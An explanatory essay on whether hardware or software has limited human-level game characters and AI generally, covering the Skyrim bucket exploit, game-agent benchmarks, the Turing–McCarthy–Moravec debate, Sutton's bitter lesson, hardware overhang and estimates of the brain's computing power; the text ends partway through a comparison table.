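# Hardware versus software as the limit on human-level game characters

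## What does it mean to say that hardware or software is the limit?

A non-player character (NPC) is a video game character that the computer controls, such as an enemy, a companion or a shopkeeper. Games have had NPCs for decades, but few behave as a person would. Some people blame hardware, arguing that a character with a person's abilities would need more computing power than is available. Others blame software, arguing that computers have been fast enough for a long time but the right programs were missing. Researchers have the same disagreement about human-level artificial agents in general.

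Belethor runs a general store in the 2011 role-playing game *The Elder Scrolls V: Skyrim*. He trades, repeats a few lines and objects to theft if he sees it. But The Escapist's *Skyrim bucket robbery is a testament to player creativity* describes how a player can lower a bucket over his head and then empty the shelves while he keeps mumbling his sales talk. According to PC Gamer's *Tragic*, this works because the game checks only whether the character has a clear line of sight to the thief, and the bucket blocks it.

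A person in Belethor's place would take the bucket off. He would also remember the thief the next morning, warn the other traders, haggle, refuse to buy back his own stock, and understand questions that the game's menu does not offer. *Human-level AI's Killer Application* (Laird and van Lent, 2000) called for game characters with abilities of this kind, and observed that the supporting characters of the time gave "canned responses" to menu choices and keywords. The loophole involves more than eyesight. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025), which places the trick in an earlier game of the same series, treats it as a failure to give characters any working notion of social norms.

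### Three meanings of human-level behaviour

"Human-level" can mean that a character seems human to observers, that it plays as well as people do, or that it can handle whatever a person could in the same world. A character can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

Alan Turing proposed a test in 1950 of whether a machine can seem human, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, points out that such a test measures what people believe about the machine and discourages it from appearing too clever. Świechowski and Ślęzak note a similar difficulty in shooting games, where perfect aim gives a computer player away, but a bot without it is often too weak to be believable. The word "believable" is also ambiguous. *Automatable Evaluation Method Oriented toward Behaviour Believability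 for Video Games* (2010) explains that it can mean either good at playing a role or indistinguishable from a human player. The difference matters for a shopkeeper, because a convincing merchant should not behave like someone with a controller who is pretending to be a merchant.

An experiment at the games company Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology shows that seeming human and playing well can be very different things. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) built three computer-controlled teams for a two-against-two shooting game in which a side wins by holding a zone for eight seconds.

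One team ran on a behaviour tree, a hand-written set of branching rules: if health is low, retreat; otherwise, if the zone is close, defend it; otherwise, if an enemy is in view, attack; otherwise, walk towards the zone. Another team learned the whole game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts to earn more. The third team combined four skills, each learned separately by reinforcement learning, with a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. About twice a second, the language model received a written description of the match and chose a skill for each player.

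The behaviour tree won 51.5% of a thousand matches against the team with the language model, which won 46.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Both beat the team that had learned everything at once. Fifteen people then played against all three, and nine of them found the team with the language model the most human-like. Five chose the team that had learned everything at once and only one chose the behaviour tree, although the behaviour tree won 13.3% of its matches against people and the other team won 1.1%. Fifteen people is a small sample, and even the team with the language model averaged only 2.8 out of 5 for human-likeness.

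Playing well in one game is equally weak evidence of being able to cope with the unexpected. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls strong performance within one game and transfer to another "separate achievements". *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets a standard for the wider ability: a machine should learn any game that people might design for one another as well as a typical person does with the same amount of play. In early 2026, the best of the seven models tested reached 8.5% of the median human score across a hundred short games.

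Newer models have come much closer to human play, at least in games without a clock. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains twenty text games with hidden and often perverse rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not). Claude Opus 5.5 reached an average peak score of 80.1, against 84.3 for the best human play. Averaged over all attempts, the model led by 61.0 to 53.5. On *DiG-bench* (2026), another set of 70 games with undisclosed rules, models scored 57 points out of 70 when the best model was counted for each game, but only 9 out of 20 in the top two tiers. At least one person beat every game at the first attempt.

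The three standards may well have different limits. A character can seem human with very little computation if its writers foresee what players will do. Belethor, for example, passes for a merchant until a player puts a bucket over his head. Skill at a single game can come from practice, and the amount of practice depends on the computing power available for training. Responses to unforeseen events can't be scripted or rehearsed, so the character has to work them out while the player waits, and both the generality of the program and the speed of the machine matter.

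### Hardware, software and where data belongs

Hardware is the physical machine. Its central processor carries out varied instructions quickly, one after another, whereas a graphics processor (GPU) performs many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same arithmetic suits neural networks, and Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Drives More Realistic Gaming* describes games that now use GPUs for characters as well. A graphics card also has its own video memory (VRAM), which a game must share with any AI model on the same card, so a card that is fast enough to run a model may still have too little memory to hold it.

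Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for the H800, a graphics processor for data centres. At that speed, one chip would perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Real work runs well below the peak, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of it for the main stage of training.

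Software is harder to define, because writers disagree about whether it includes training data, the text or recorded play from which a model learns. CSET's 2020 policy paper *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* counts data, algorithms and computing power as three separate ingredients. The research group Epoch AI counts algorithms and data together as software in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* uses "software progress" to mean getting the same abilities from less computation and less data, which makes the quantity of data an input, like electricity.

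Epoch AI's usage fits the question of hardware versus software best. Data belongs with software in a two-way division because a better collection of text, like a better algorithm, can improve a model without any change of machine. Trained models are still hard to classify. A trained model is software, since it is a file of numbers that anyone can copy, but producing the file may have taken thousands of chips. If a game from 2011 lacked such a file, it lacked a program, but whether the machines of 2011 could have produced one is a separate question.

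### Four quantities of computing power

"More computing power" can therefore refer to different machines at different times. Training compute is the total used to produce a model. Inference compute is what the model uses each time it runs, so a shopkeeper character needs it for every sentence it speaks. A studio that uses somebody else's model may never pay for training, but someone must keep paying for inference as long as people play the game.

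Inference also takes time. The delay between an event, such as a customer speaking, and the character's response is called latency. In the shooting game at Electronic Arts, the simulation advanced fifty times a second and the learned skills chose movements 12.5 times a second, while the language model made about two decisions a second. Hösch and colleagues used the language model only for strategy because language models respond too slowly to steer and shoot.

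Researchers also need computing power for experiments, before there is any model to run. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the figures were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest went to trial runs, generating training data, basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of computation was probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Even so, the estimates suggest that a shortage of hardware can hold back the discovery of software, which makes it harder to treat the two as competing explanations.

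The player's machine can spare much less computing power for characters. Research projects can give a whole cluster to one opponent, but a commercial game has to run its characters on a single consumer machine that is also drawing the world, as Świechowski and Ślęzak stress. An article in Game Developer (2000) described a programmer who had 20% of the processor's time for an entire city of pedestrians, drivers and characters. At sixty frames a second, that is about 3.3 milliseconds per frame for everyone in the city. The allowance later grew, and ACM Queue suggested that fast graphics cards had helped by taking over work from the central processor. If a language model runs on the player's own graphics card, characters and graphics again compete for the same chip. Running the model in a distant data centre avoids this, but it needs a network connection and each conversation costs money.

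### A test for the limit

A factor is a binding constraint if improving it, while leaving the other alone, improves the result. *Skyrim* comes close to a test of this. *PC Gamer* reports that the bucket trick still worked when the game was re-released on newer, faster consoles. In *Starfield*, a later game from the same studio, putting a bucket on a character's head no longer seems to hide a theft. Faster hardware did not stop the theft, but a software change seems to have done so. The change did little to help characters cope with the bucket, since they still ignore it and leave it on.

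Ying and colleagues carried out something like the hardware half of the test. Their models were too slow to play in real time, so the game paused after each second of play until the next set of moves was ready. For the player, this has the same effect as running on an immensely faster machine. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as people and still scored below a tenth of the human median, so speed alone does not explain their low scores. In a game that did not pause, their slowness would have been a further obstacle. Hardware may still have mattered in a broader sense, because a larger model trained with more compute might have done better.

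On the software side, Li and colleagues kept one model, Claude Opus 5, and changed the program around it. Its average peak score was 53.4 with a bare program that discarded all memory between attempts, and 74.5 with OpenCode, which lets the model consult earlier feedback and run calculations before it acts. The bare program is a low baseline, and the best of the other methods reached 66.1. The comparison also doesn't hold inference compute fixed, so it is not a pure test of software, although changing the program lowered the estimated cost in some cases.

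Often both factors pass the test at once. Laird, in an article of about 2001, gave development costs and a lack of processing power together as the reasons why games showed so little intelligence. An invented example makes the consequence plain. Suppose that a shopkeeper program chooses its next action by comparing possible actions during the half second that a customer will wait, and that it behaves better the more of them it compares. A new machine performs ten times as many operations per second. A new program needs a quarter as many operations for each comparison. The number of actions compared is then:

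| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 100 |
| New program | 40 | 400 |

Starting from 10 comparisons, either improvement helps without the other, so both are binding. Together they multiply the result by 40, but there is no single way to divide the credit, because the amount each adds depends on the order. If the studio buys the machine first, the machine adds 90 comparisons and the program then adds 300. If it installs the program first, the program adds 30 and the machine then adds 360. The machine multiplies the result by ten and the program by four in either order, so one can say that the machine improved more. Which of them prevented a good shopkeeper, however, depends on how good he has to be. If a convincing shopkeeper needs 30 comparisons, either improvement is enough. If he needs 50, only the machine is enough, and if he needs 200, the studio needs both.

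Researchers also use this kind of multiplication to describe real models. Epoch AI defines "effective compute" as training compute times the efficiency gain from better software, which others call the compute-equivalent gain. The invented table simplifies the real case by assuming that the new program gives a fourfold gain on either machine. Some real methods give larger gains as the amount of computation grows. If the shopkeeper's program were one of them, the last cell would hold more than 400, and nobody could have measured the program's full benefit on the old machine.

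## Why have some researchers held that computers were already fast enough?

The view that computers lacked the right programs more than power is almost as old as electronic computing. The strongest form of this view is that a machine already in use could behave like a person with the right program. In the shopkeeper example, the new program would be good enough on the old machine. Many writers hold only that software is the bigger obstacle, which leaves open whether better hardware is also needed.

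### Turing's estimate

Turing (1950) proposed a conversational test, the imitation game, and estimated how much storage a machine would need to play it. He reported guesses of between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ bits for the storage capacity of the brain. He preferred the lower figures and thought that most of the capacity probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits (about 125 megabytes), "at any rate against a blind man". Engineers could already provide about 10⁷ bits, a hundredth of that.

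Alan Turing thought the computers of his time were probably fast enough. The parts that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which left a margin for losses of speed elsewhere. Since he also expected engineers to supply the storage, he concluded that "the problem is mainly one of programming".

Turing then estimated the labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits, enough to fill the store if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that it would be easy to program, and he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The experimenter would teach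 one such machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again.

Turing's figures for storage and speed describe the finished machine. He gave none for the computation a child machine would use while it learned, or for the machines that learned badly and had to be replaced. In modern terms, he estimated something close to inference compute and left out training compute and experiments.

### McCarthy's stronger claim

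John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, went further than Turing. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) considered whether computers were fast enough to be intelligent. His opinion was that those of thirty years earlier, about 1977, had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He noted that some people thought much faster computers were needed as well as new ideas.

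McCarthy's target was also more demanding than Turing's. The imitation game tests whether a machine can seem human, whereas McCarthy wanted programs that could solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people do. He thought programs already had plenty of speed and memory but could do only what their designers understood well enough to write down. As a result, they had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers and lacked others that two-year-olds have. If a program needed a great deal of computation to match people, as in his main example of chess, he took that as proof that its designers did not understand the task.

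In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the weaker claim that programmers were not writing much better software as computers became faster. Indexing the files on his laptop had once taken about an hour, but ten years later the job ran overnight on a far faster laptop. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections, and many algorithms take much more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. Small incompatibilities between old and new parts could also break large programs. Lanier acknowledged that speech recognition and translation had improved.

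Lanier's laptop example shows that a faster processor does not always give a better result, but the old processor may still have been too slow for anything more ambitious. A slow connection to the disk is also a hardware limit.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the comparison more directly in *The Singularity*, writing that "the biggest bottleneck on the path to AI is software, not hardware". He thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. He would have been surprised to see it within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He made this judgement about the history of the field in passing, without working through cases.

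Ray Kurzweil, one of the forecasters Lanier had criticised, agreed that enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient. In *One Half an Argument*, his reply published by Edge, he denied that software was standing still. He estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years and processor price-performance about every year. Over twelve years, productivity would grow about fourfold and price-performance about four-thousandfold. But he was measuring how much a small team of programmers could build. A program can be quick to write and slow to run, so his figures don't show what the older machines could have done.

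### Moravec's case for raw power

The opposing case, that computers were too slow, began with vision, which Turing had set aside. Hans Moravec, a student of McCarthy's, was working on computer vision in the early 1970s and found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times as powerful as such computers. He blamed this gap for the field's disappointing progress and thought that falling prices could close it in about ten years.

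Moravec compared AI with flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak, heavy engines found it very difficult. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", even a bad design, and the builders can then learn aerodynamics by flying it. He believed researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems but had no machine that could run them. They therefore spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing power, which might not exist, when a faster machine would have let them try competing approaches and keep the best.

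More computing power also makes programs easier to write. Moravec observed that programmers can produce a working program sooner in a convenient language than in efficient machine code, though he estimated that the most convenient option needed ten to a hundred times as much computing power. McCarthy was asking what the best possible program could do on a given machine, while Moravec cared more about which programs people could find and finish in a reasonable time, which depends partly on the machine.

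McCarthy answered the same month in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, which was a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. He thought the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false".

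He also argued from Moravec's own figures, which implied that the laboratory's computer could fully process a million-pixel image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and that a newer model could do it in about nine. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if Moravec had a brute-force solution to vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it, even if it ran slowly.

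This is a good argument, because slow hardware better explains why a program takes a long time to answer than why it never answers. But the argument is weaker if the work takes many attempts. On a machine a million times too slow, one second of human-level thought would take eleven and a half days. A researcher could wait that long for a finished program, but not for each of the thousands of faulty versions that might come before it. McCarthy conceded much of this in the same comments, where he wrote that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase. He and Moravec still disagreed about whether the increase was strictly necessary, but much less about whether it would help.

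Moravec (1998) offered further evidence in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, arguing that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers. When common computers reached ten million instructions per second, programs could read most printed text, but they relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of letters. At a hundred million, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything that way. Speech recognition had developed similarly. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's power in the 2020s. He also expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, and then copy the results into every robot.

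In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) doubted that Moravec's examples were representative. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those problems seemed to need so much processing. They had instead chosen problems on which they believed programs were limited by a lack of knowledge. If they were right, faster processors would not have helped much with those problems, and Moravec's examples could not show otherwise. Moravec replied that most of human intelligence was unconscious and needed both enormous processing power and enormous knowledge. On that view, faster machines are not enough, because they do not supply the knowledge by themselves.

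Hanson also asked whether progress would speed up if most researchers lost their jobs and the rest got supercomputers. In Moravec's simple model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become powerful enough. Ten researchers with supercomputers could reach it in year 14, provided they made all the same discoveries. Moravec doubted that ten people could, because discoveries depend on luck and many attempts. The model cannot show that computing power sets the pace, because Moravec assumed that AI arrives when machines reach a certain speed. His admission that people would become the bottleneck if a few of them had enough computing power is more useful.

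Moravec's forecasts slipped as well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in 1974 he had thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the necessary machine in about ten years. Thirty years later, his estimate of the power required was a hundred times higher, and he expected a $1,000 computer to provide it by about 2030. Nobody funded such a project, so there is little evidence about whether it would have worked. But his estimate of the power required changed so much that it is a weak basis for predicting a date.

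### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reached a similar conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), based on the methods that had succeeded by then. He argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. The general methods he named were search, in which a program examines many possibilities, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience.

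Chess and Go were two of his cases. Another was a 1970s speech recognition competition funded by DARPA, the US military research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models that needed much more computation, and these won. Computer vision researchers likewise once wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learn what to look for.

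According to Sutton, the computing power available to a researcher hardly changes during one project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve the result. Over a longer period, computing becomes much cheaper, and the knowledge that once helped makes a program harder to scale up. Hand-built programs then stop improving, while general methods continue to improve.

Search and learning, the methods Sutton describes, are software, though his essay is often read as a victory for hardware. Their advantage appears only on a large machine, like that of the shopkeeper program whose gain grows with the amount of computation. Sutton and McCarthy could agree that chess programs won by computing more than people do and still disagree about what researchers should do next. McCarthy wanted them to find the missing mechanisms, while Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for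 anyone to write down, so researchers should build methods that discover them. If Sutton is right, a program for human-level behaviour on a 1977 computer might exist but be impossible for people to write by hand.

Sutton chose his cases with hindsight, and he says little about problems on which extra computation brought no progress. His cases are good evidence against relying on hand-written knowledge. They show which methods won, but not that those methods used as little computation as possible.

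### Shulman and Sandberg's analysis

If hardware is the limit, one can try to predict when human-level AI will arrive from the price of computers. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument of this kind, which they attributed to Moravec and other writers. It assumes that inexpensive computers will exceed the processing power of the brain within several decades, and that researchers will probably write the software within another two decades after that. Human-level AI would then probably arrive before 2060. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of a talk on the paper, gives looser dates, with cheap hardware by about 2040 and human-level AI within thirty years of that. The argument also assumes that human-level AI would cause an intelligence explosion (the "singularity" in both titles), in which AI systems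 rapidly design better ones.

Sandberg found the forecast of cheap hardware "pretty plausible". He was somewhat less sure of the intelligence explosion, but thought it moderately plausible because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics such as Lanier and Chalmers usually dispute the step from hardware to software. People can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it, so its arrival is no particular reason to expect the program within twenty or thirty years.

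Shulman and Sandberg looked for evidence that better hardware improves AI. They found a weak connection in many fields, but clear benefits in chess, text processing and computer vision. Faster machines also made larger datasets usable, and the spread of computing drew more people into the field, but better software often brought larger improvements. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but Sandberg saw no comparable growth in machine intelligence.

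That comparison has two weaknesses. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what a billionfold improvement in it would look like. And the world's computing capacity doesn't show how much power AI researchers had. Moravec recalled that their machines stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990, as laboratories replaced million-dollar mainframes with much cheaper workstations of equal power. So slow progress in AI during the first twenty years of the period is poor evidence that more power would not have helped.

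Shulman and Sandberg explained slow progress as a serial bottleneck, meaning that some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Researchers must design an experiment, run it and see the result before they know what to try next. Ten thousand people working for one year put in as many hours as a thousand people working for ten, but they probably cannot get as far, because they have less time for one result to lead to another. Important ideas are also rare. If this is right, neither money nor hardware can speed up the work much, and progress will be slow, uneven and hard to predict.

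A fast computer can shorten the time it takes to run each experiment, which was Moravec's point about comparing rival schemes. It does less to shorten the time people spend thinking of the next experiment. How severe the bottleneck is therefore depends on how much of the wait is computation, which varies between fields.

### Why a software limit leaves spare hardware

Shulman and Sandberg were mainly interested in what would happen after the first success. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as having enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. This happens when software is the limit, because computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the program.

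Suppose a human-level program needs a computer that costs a laboratory's entire budget, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. If the program is ready as soon as the laboratory can afford the computer, the laboratory can run one copy. If researchers take another twenty years to develop the program, computing power per dollar will have doubled ten times, and the same budget will run 1,024 copies, or fewer copies at higher speed.

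If hardware is the limit, there is no such surplus. The software is ready before the hardware, and researchers run it as soon as they can afford a fast enough computer. They can then add copies only as fast as hardware improves or they find more money. Sandberg concluded that an early intelligence explosion would probably begin gradually and a late one suddenly, and that it would be hard to argue consistently for a late, smooth one. He considered a sudden one more dangerous because it would give societies little time to prepare.

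The contrast works best if creating the first AI takes about as much hardware as running it. Trained models break this assumption. In Moravec's picture of robot factories, the training computer is a thousand times as powerful as the one inside each robot. A company that could barely afford the training computer would have been held back by hardware, but once training finished, it could run a thousand copies on the same machine. A limit on training compute can therefore leave an overhang of inference compute. A game studio might find its first convincing shopkeeper extremely expensive but be able to add a thousand more fairly cheaply.

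### Can anyone test the claim?

McCarthy's statement about the computers of 1977 implies that a suitable program exists. Somebody could prove him right by writing it and running it on one of those computers. Failing to find it proves very little, because people have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. Turing made a similar point about the search for laws of human behaviour. He could not imagine any circumstances in which we could say we had searched enough.

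Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. A program for human behaviour could likewise be small yet impossible to work out by watching people.

A proof that the task requires more steps or more storage than the machine had would refute McCarthy without anyone having to try every program, but nobody has one. An argument from storage looks more promising than one from speed. Moravec put the main memory of his laboratory's computer at about 9.4 million bits, less than a hundredth of the 10⁹ that Turing allowed for conversation. But Turing was guessing at how much would be enough, so less might also have been enough, and a program could have kept part of its knowledge on disk and read it back more slowly.

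McCarthy's claim seems weakest for sensing. In 2000 Moravec granted in *Ripples and Puddles* that existing hardware might plausibly be sufficient for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of data every second. This suggests that small children's skills may need far more computation, which would be another reason why programs could do some things that teenagers do but not what two-year-olds do. A game character can avoid much of the problem because the game already stores every object's position and can pass it to the character directly.

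Large trained models count against McCarthy's view in a different way. He expected progress to come from researchers who understood the mechanisms of thought and wrote them into programs. Instead, it came from something closer to Turing's child machine, trained with the large amounts of computation Sutton recommends. In 2007 McCarthy wrote that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models have since learned to use language largely by processing text, before anyone could write down how they do it. Turing had predicted that the teacher of a learning machine would often know little about what was going on inside it.

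At peak speed, one H800 graphics processor performs more operations in an hour than a computer running a million operations per second would perform in 100,000 years. Even with a full description of today's methods, no researcher in 1977 could have used them to produce a modern language model. Moravec's account of how to reach capable AI in practice has held up better than McCarthy's.

None of this rules out McCarthy's program. One successful method used a huge amount of computation, but others may need much less. Training compute is also weak evidence of the least computation that a finished program needs. McCarthy had distinguished the shortest path to AI from what existing machines could do, and he would probably have treated the amount of computation used in training as further evidence that the designers lacked understanding. But that reply would fit almost any result, because a program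 that needed little computation would count as evidence that old computers were fast enough, while one that needed a lot would only suggest that researchers still lacked the right ideas. To support McCarthy's claim directly, someone would have to fit comparable abilities into a machine with about a megabyte of main memory.

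## How much computing power might a human-level character need?

People are the only known example of human-level behaviour, so most estimates of the hardware it requires are based on how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a human brain does. A computer that fast, with the right program and enough memory, could handle whatever a person could, which is the most demanding of the three standards for a game character.

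Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed these estimates for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge by studying an old bridge over the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks, or working out how many bricks could replace its steel, may show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need fewer. Studying the brain can likewise suggest how much computing power is enough, but not the minimum needed.

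### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which carries out the first stage of vision. His own work on robot vision had taught him that detecting an edge or a movement in a small patch of an image takes about 100 calculations. About a million nerve fibres carry signals out of the retina, and he allowed each of them ten such detections per second:

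1,000,000 fibres × 10 detections × 100 calculations = 10⁹ calculations per second

By his figures, the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in brightness. Carlsmith looked at two newer neural networks that predict the signals real retinal cells send, and estimated that covering a whole retina this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. He suspects the networks are bigger than they need to be. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is also uncertain, because the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but perhaps a million times as many connections. Depending on the retina estimate and scaling factor used, the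 answer for the whole brain is anywhere from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, too wide a range to be much use by itself.

### Counting synapses

A more common method counts the signals that pass between brain cells, or neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. Each spike makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The simplest program to simulate this keeps a running total for each neuron and adds the synapse's strength to it whenever a spike arrives. Each addition takes one FLOP.

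Carlsmith's calculation then has three steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, so it has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive every second.
3. Each arrival needs 1 to 100 FLOP, so the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but Carlsmith uses a much lower rate because spikes take a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, an average of only 1.8 per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The allowance of up to 100 FLOP covers details that simple addition leaves out, such as the way a signal rises and fades. He allows a similar amount for learning, which changes the strength of synapses, though he regards this as one of the least certain parts of the estimate.

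A program must also work out when each neuron fires. This takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron with a simple model, and about a million with a detailed model of the electrical currents through the neuron's membrane. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that the task has less than a 10% chance of requiring more than 10²¹. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on this. His range depends heavily on assuming that the program does arithmetic only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update.

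Such simple models also may not work at all. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Computing speed can hardly be the obstacle with so few neurons, so what's missing is knowledge of what the neurons do.

### Limits from energy and communication

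Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least eight bits, so a computer running on the same power could perform at most roughly 10²¹ such operations per second.

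This would be a strict limit only if the brain worked by ordinary arithmetic, since a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits by keeping enough information to reconstruct its inputs. Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports still expected the true requirement to be far below the ceiling, because the brain seems to be far less efficient than physics allows. A single spike in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, releases more than ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit.

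AI Impacts instead estimated how many messages the brain's neurons pass to each other per second, then assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a small sample of computers. This gave about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check this estimate in detail. The assumption about the ratio is hard to defend, since engineers can choose how much of a machine's resources to devote to moving data.

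### The argument for a single graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the physicist-turned-AI-researcher Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people already know how to build such an AI and have had about three years to make it efficient.

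Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's synapse count but prefers the lower figures of 10¹⁴ synapses and one FLOP per spike, which give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He would then divide the total by perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's methods would not need to imitate its cells, though he admits he cannot justify the exact factor. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper bound, and puts the card's speed at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

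In December 2025 he gave an example from games. The Super Nintendo, a 1990 console, ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to make his emulator keep up on a 3,000-megahertz PC, though less faithful emulators had run the same games well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the V100, a data-centre chip. Someone who didn't know how it worked might count one operation per transistor per clock tick, which would overestimate its speed by a factor of about 200,000.

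These examples show that copying a machine's parts can take much more computing power than copying what it does, but not how much computing power this would save for a brain. The people who wrote the rough emulators knew which details a player would notice, whereas neuroscientists don't know what most circuits in the brain are for. Some of the chemistry inside neurons may also do useful work that would take a lot of computing power to reproduce, in which case the estimate based on counting synapses would be too low.

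Byrnes's memory estimate is more unusual. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, such as vocabulary and facts about celebrities, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 GB. As a check, he notes that storing 100 bits a second for 25 years gives about the same total. His estimate implies only a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He explains this low figure by noting that synapses calculate as well as store information, so one piece of knowledge may need a thousand synapses if a thousand calculations use it.

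In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. But Byrnes didn't change his 75% figure.

### Comparing speed and memory

The table compares these estimates with three machines. The synapse row assumes one byte of storage per synapse, and the machines' speeds are theoretical peaks.

| | Operations per second | Memory | Precision of each number |
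|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimates for the brain** | | | |
| Retina, scaled up by weight | 10¹⁴ | – | – |
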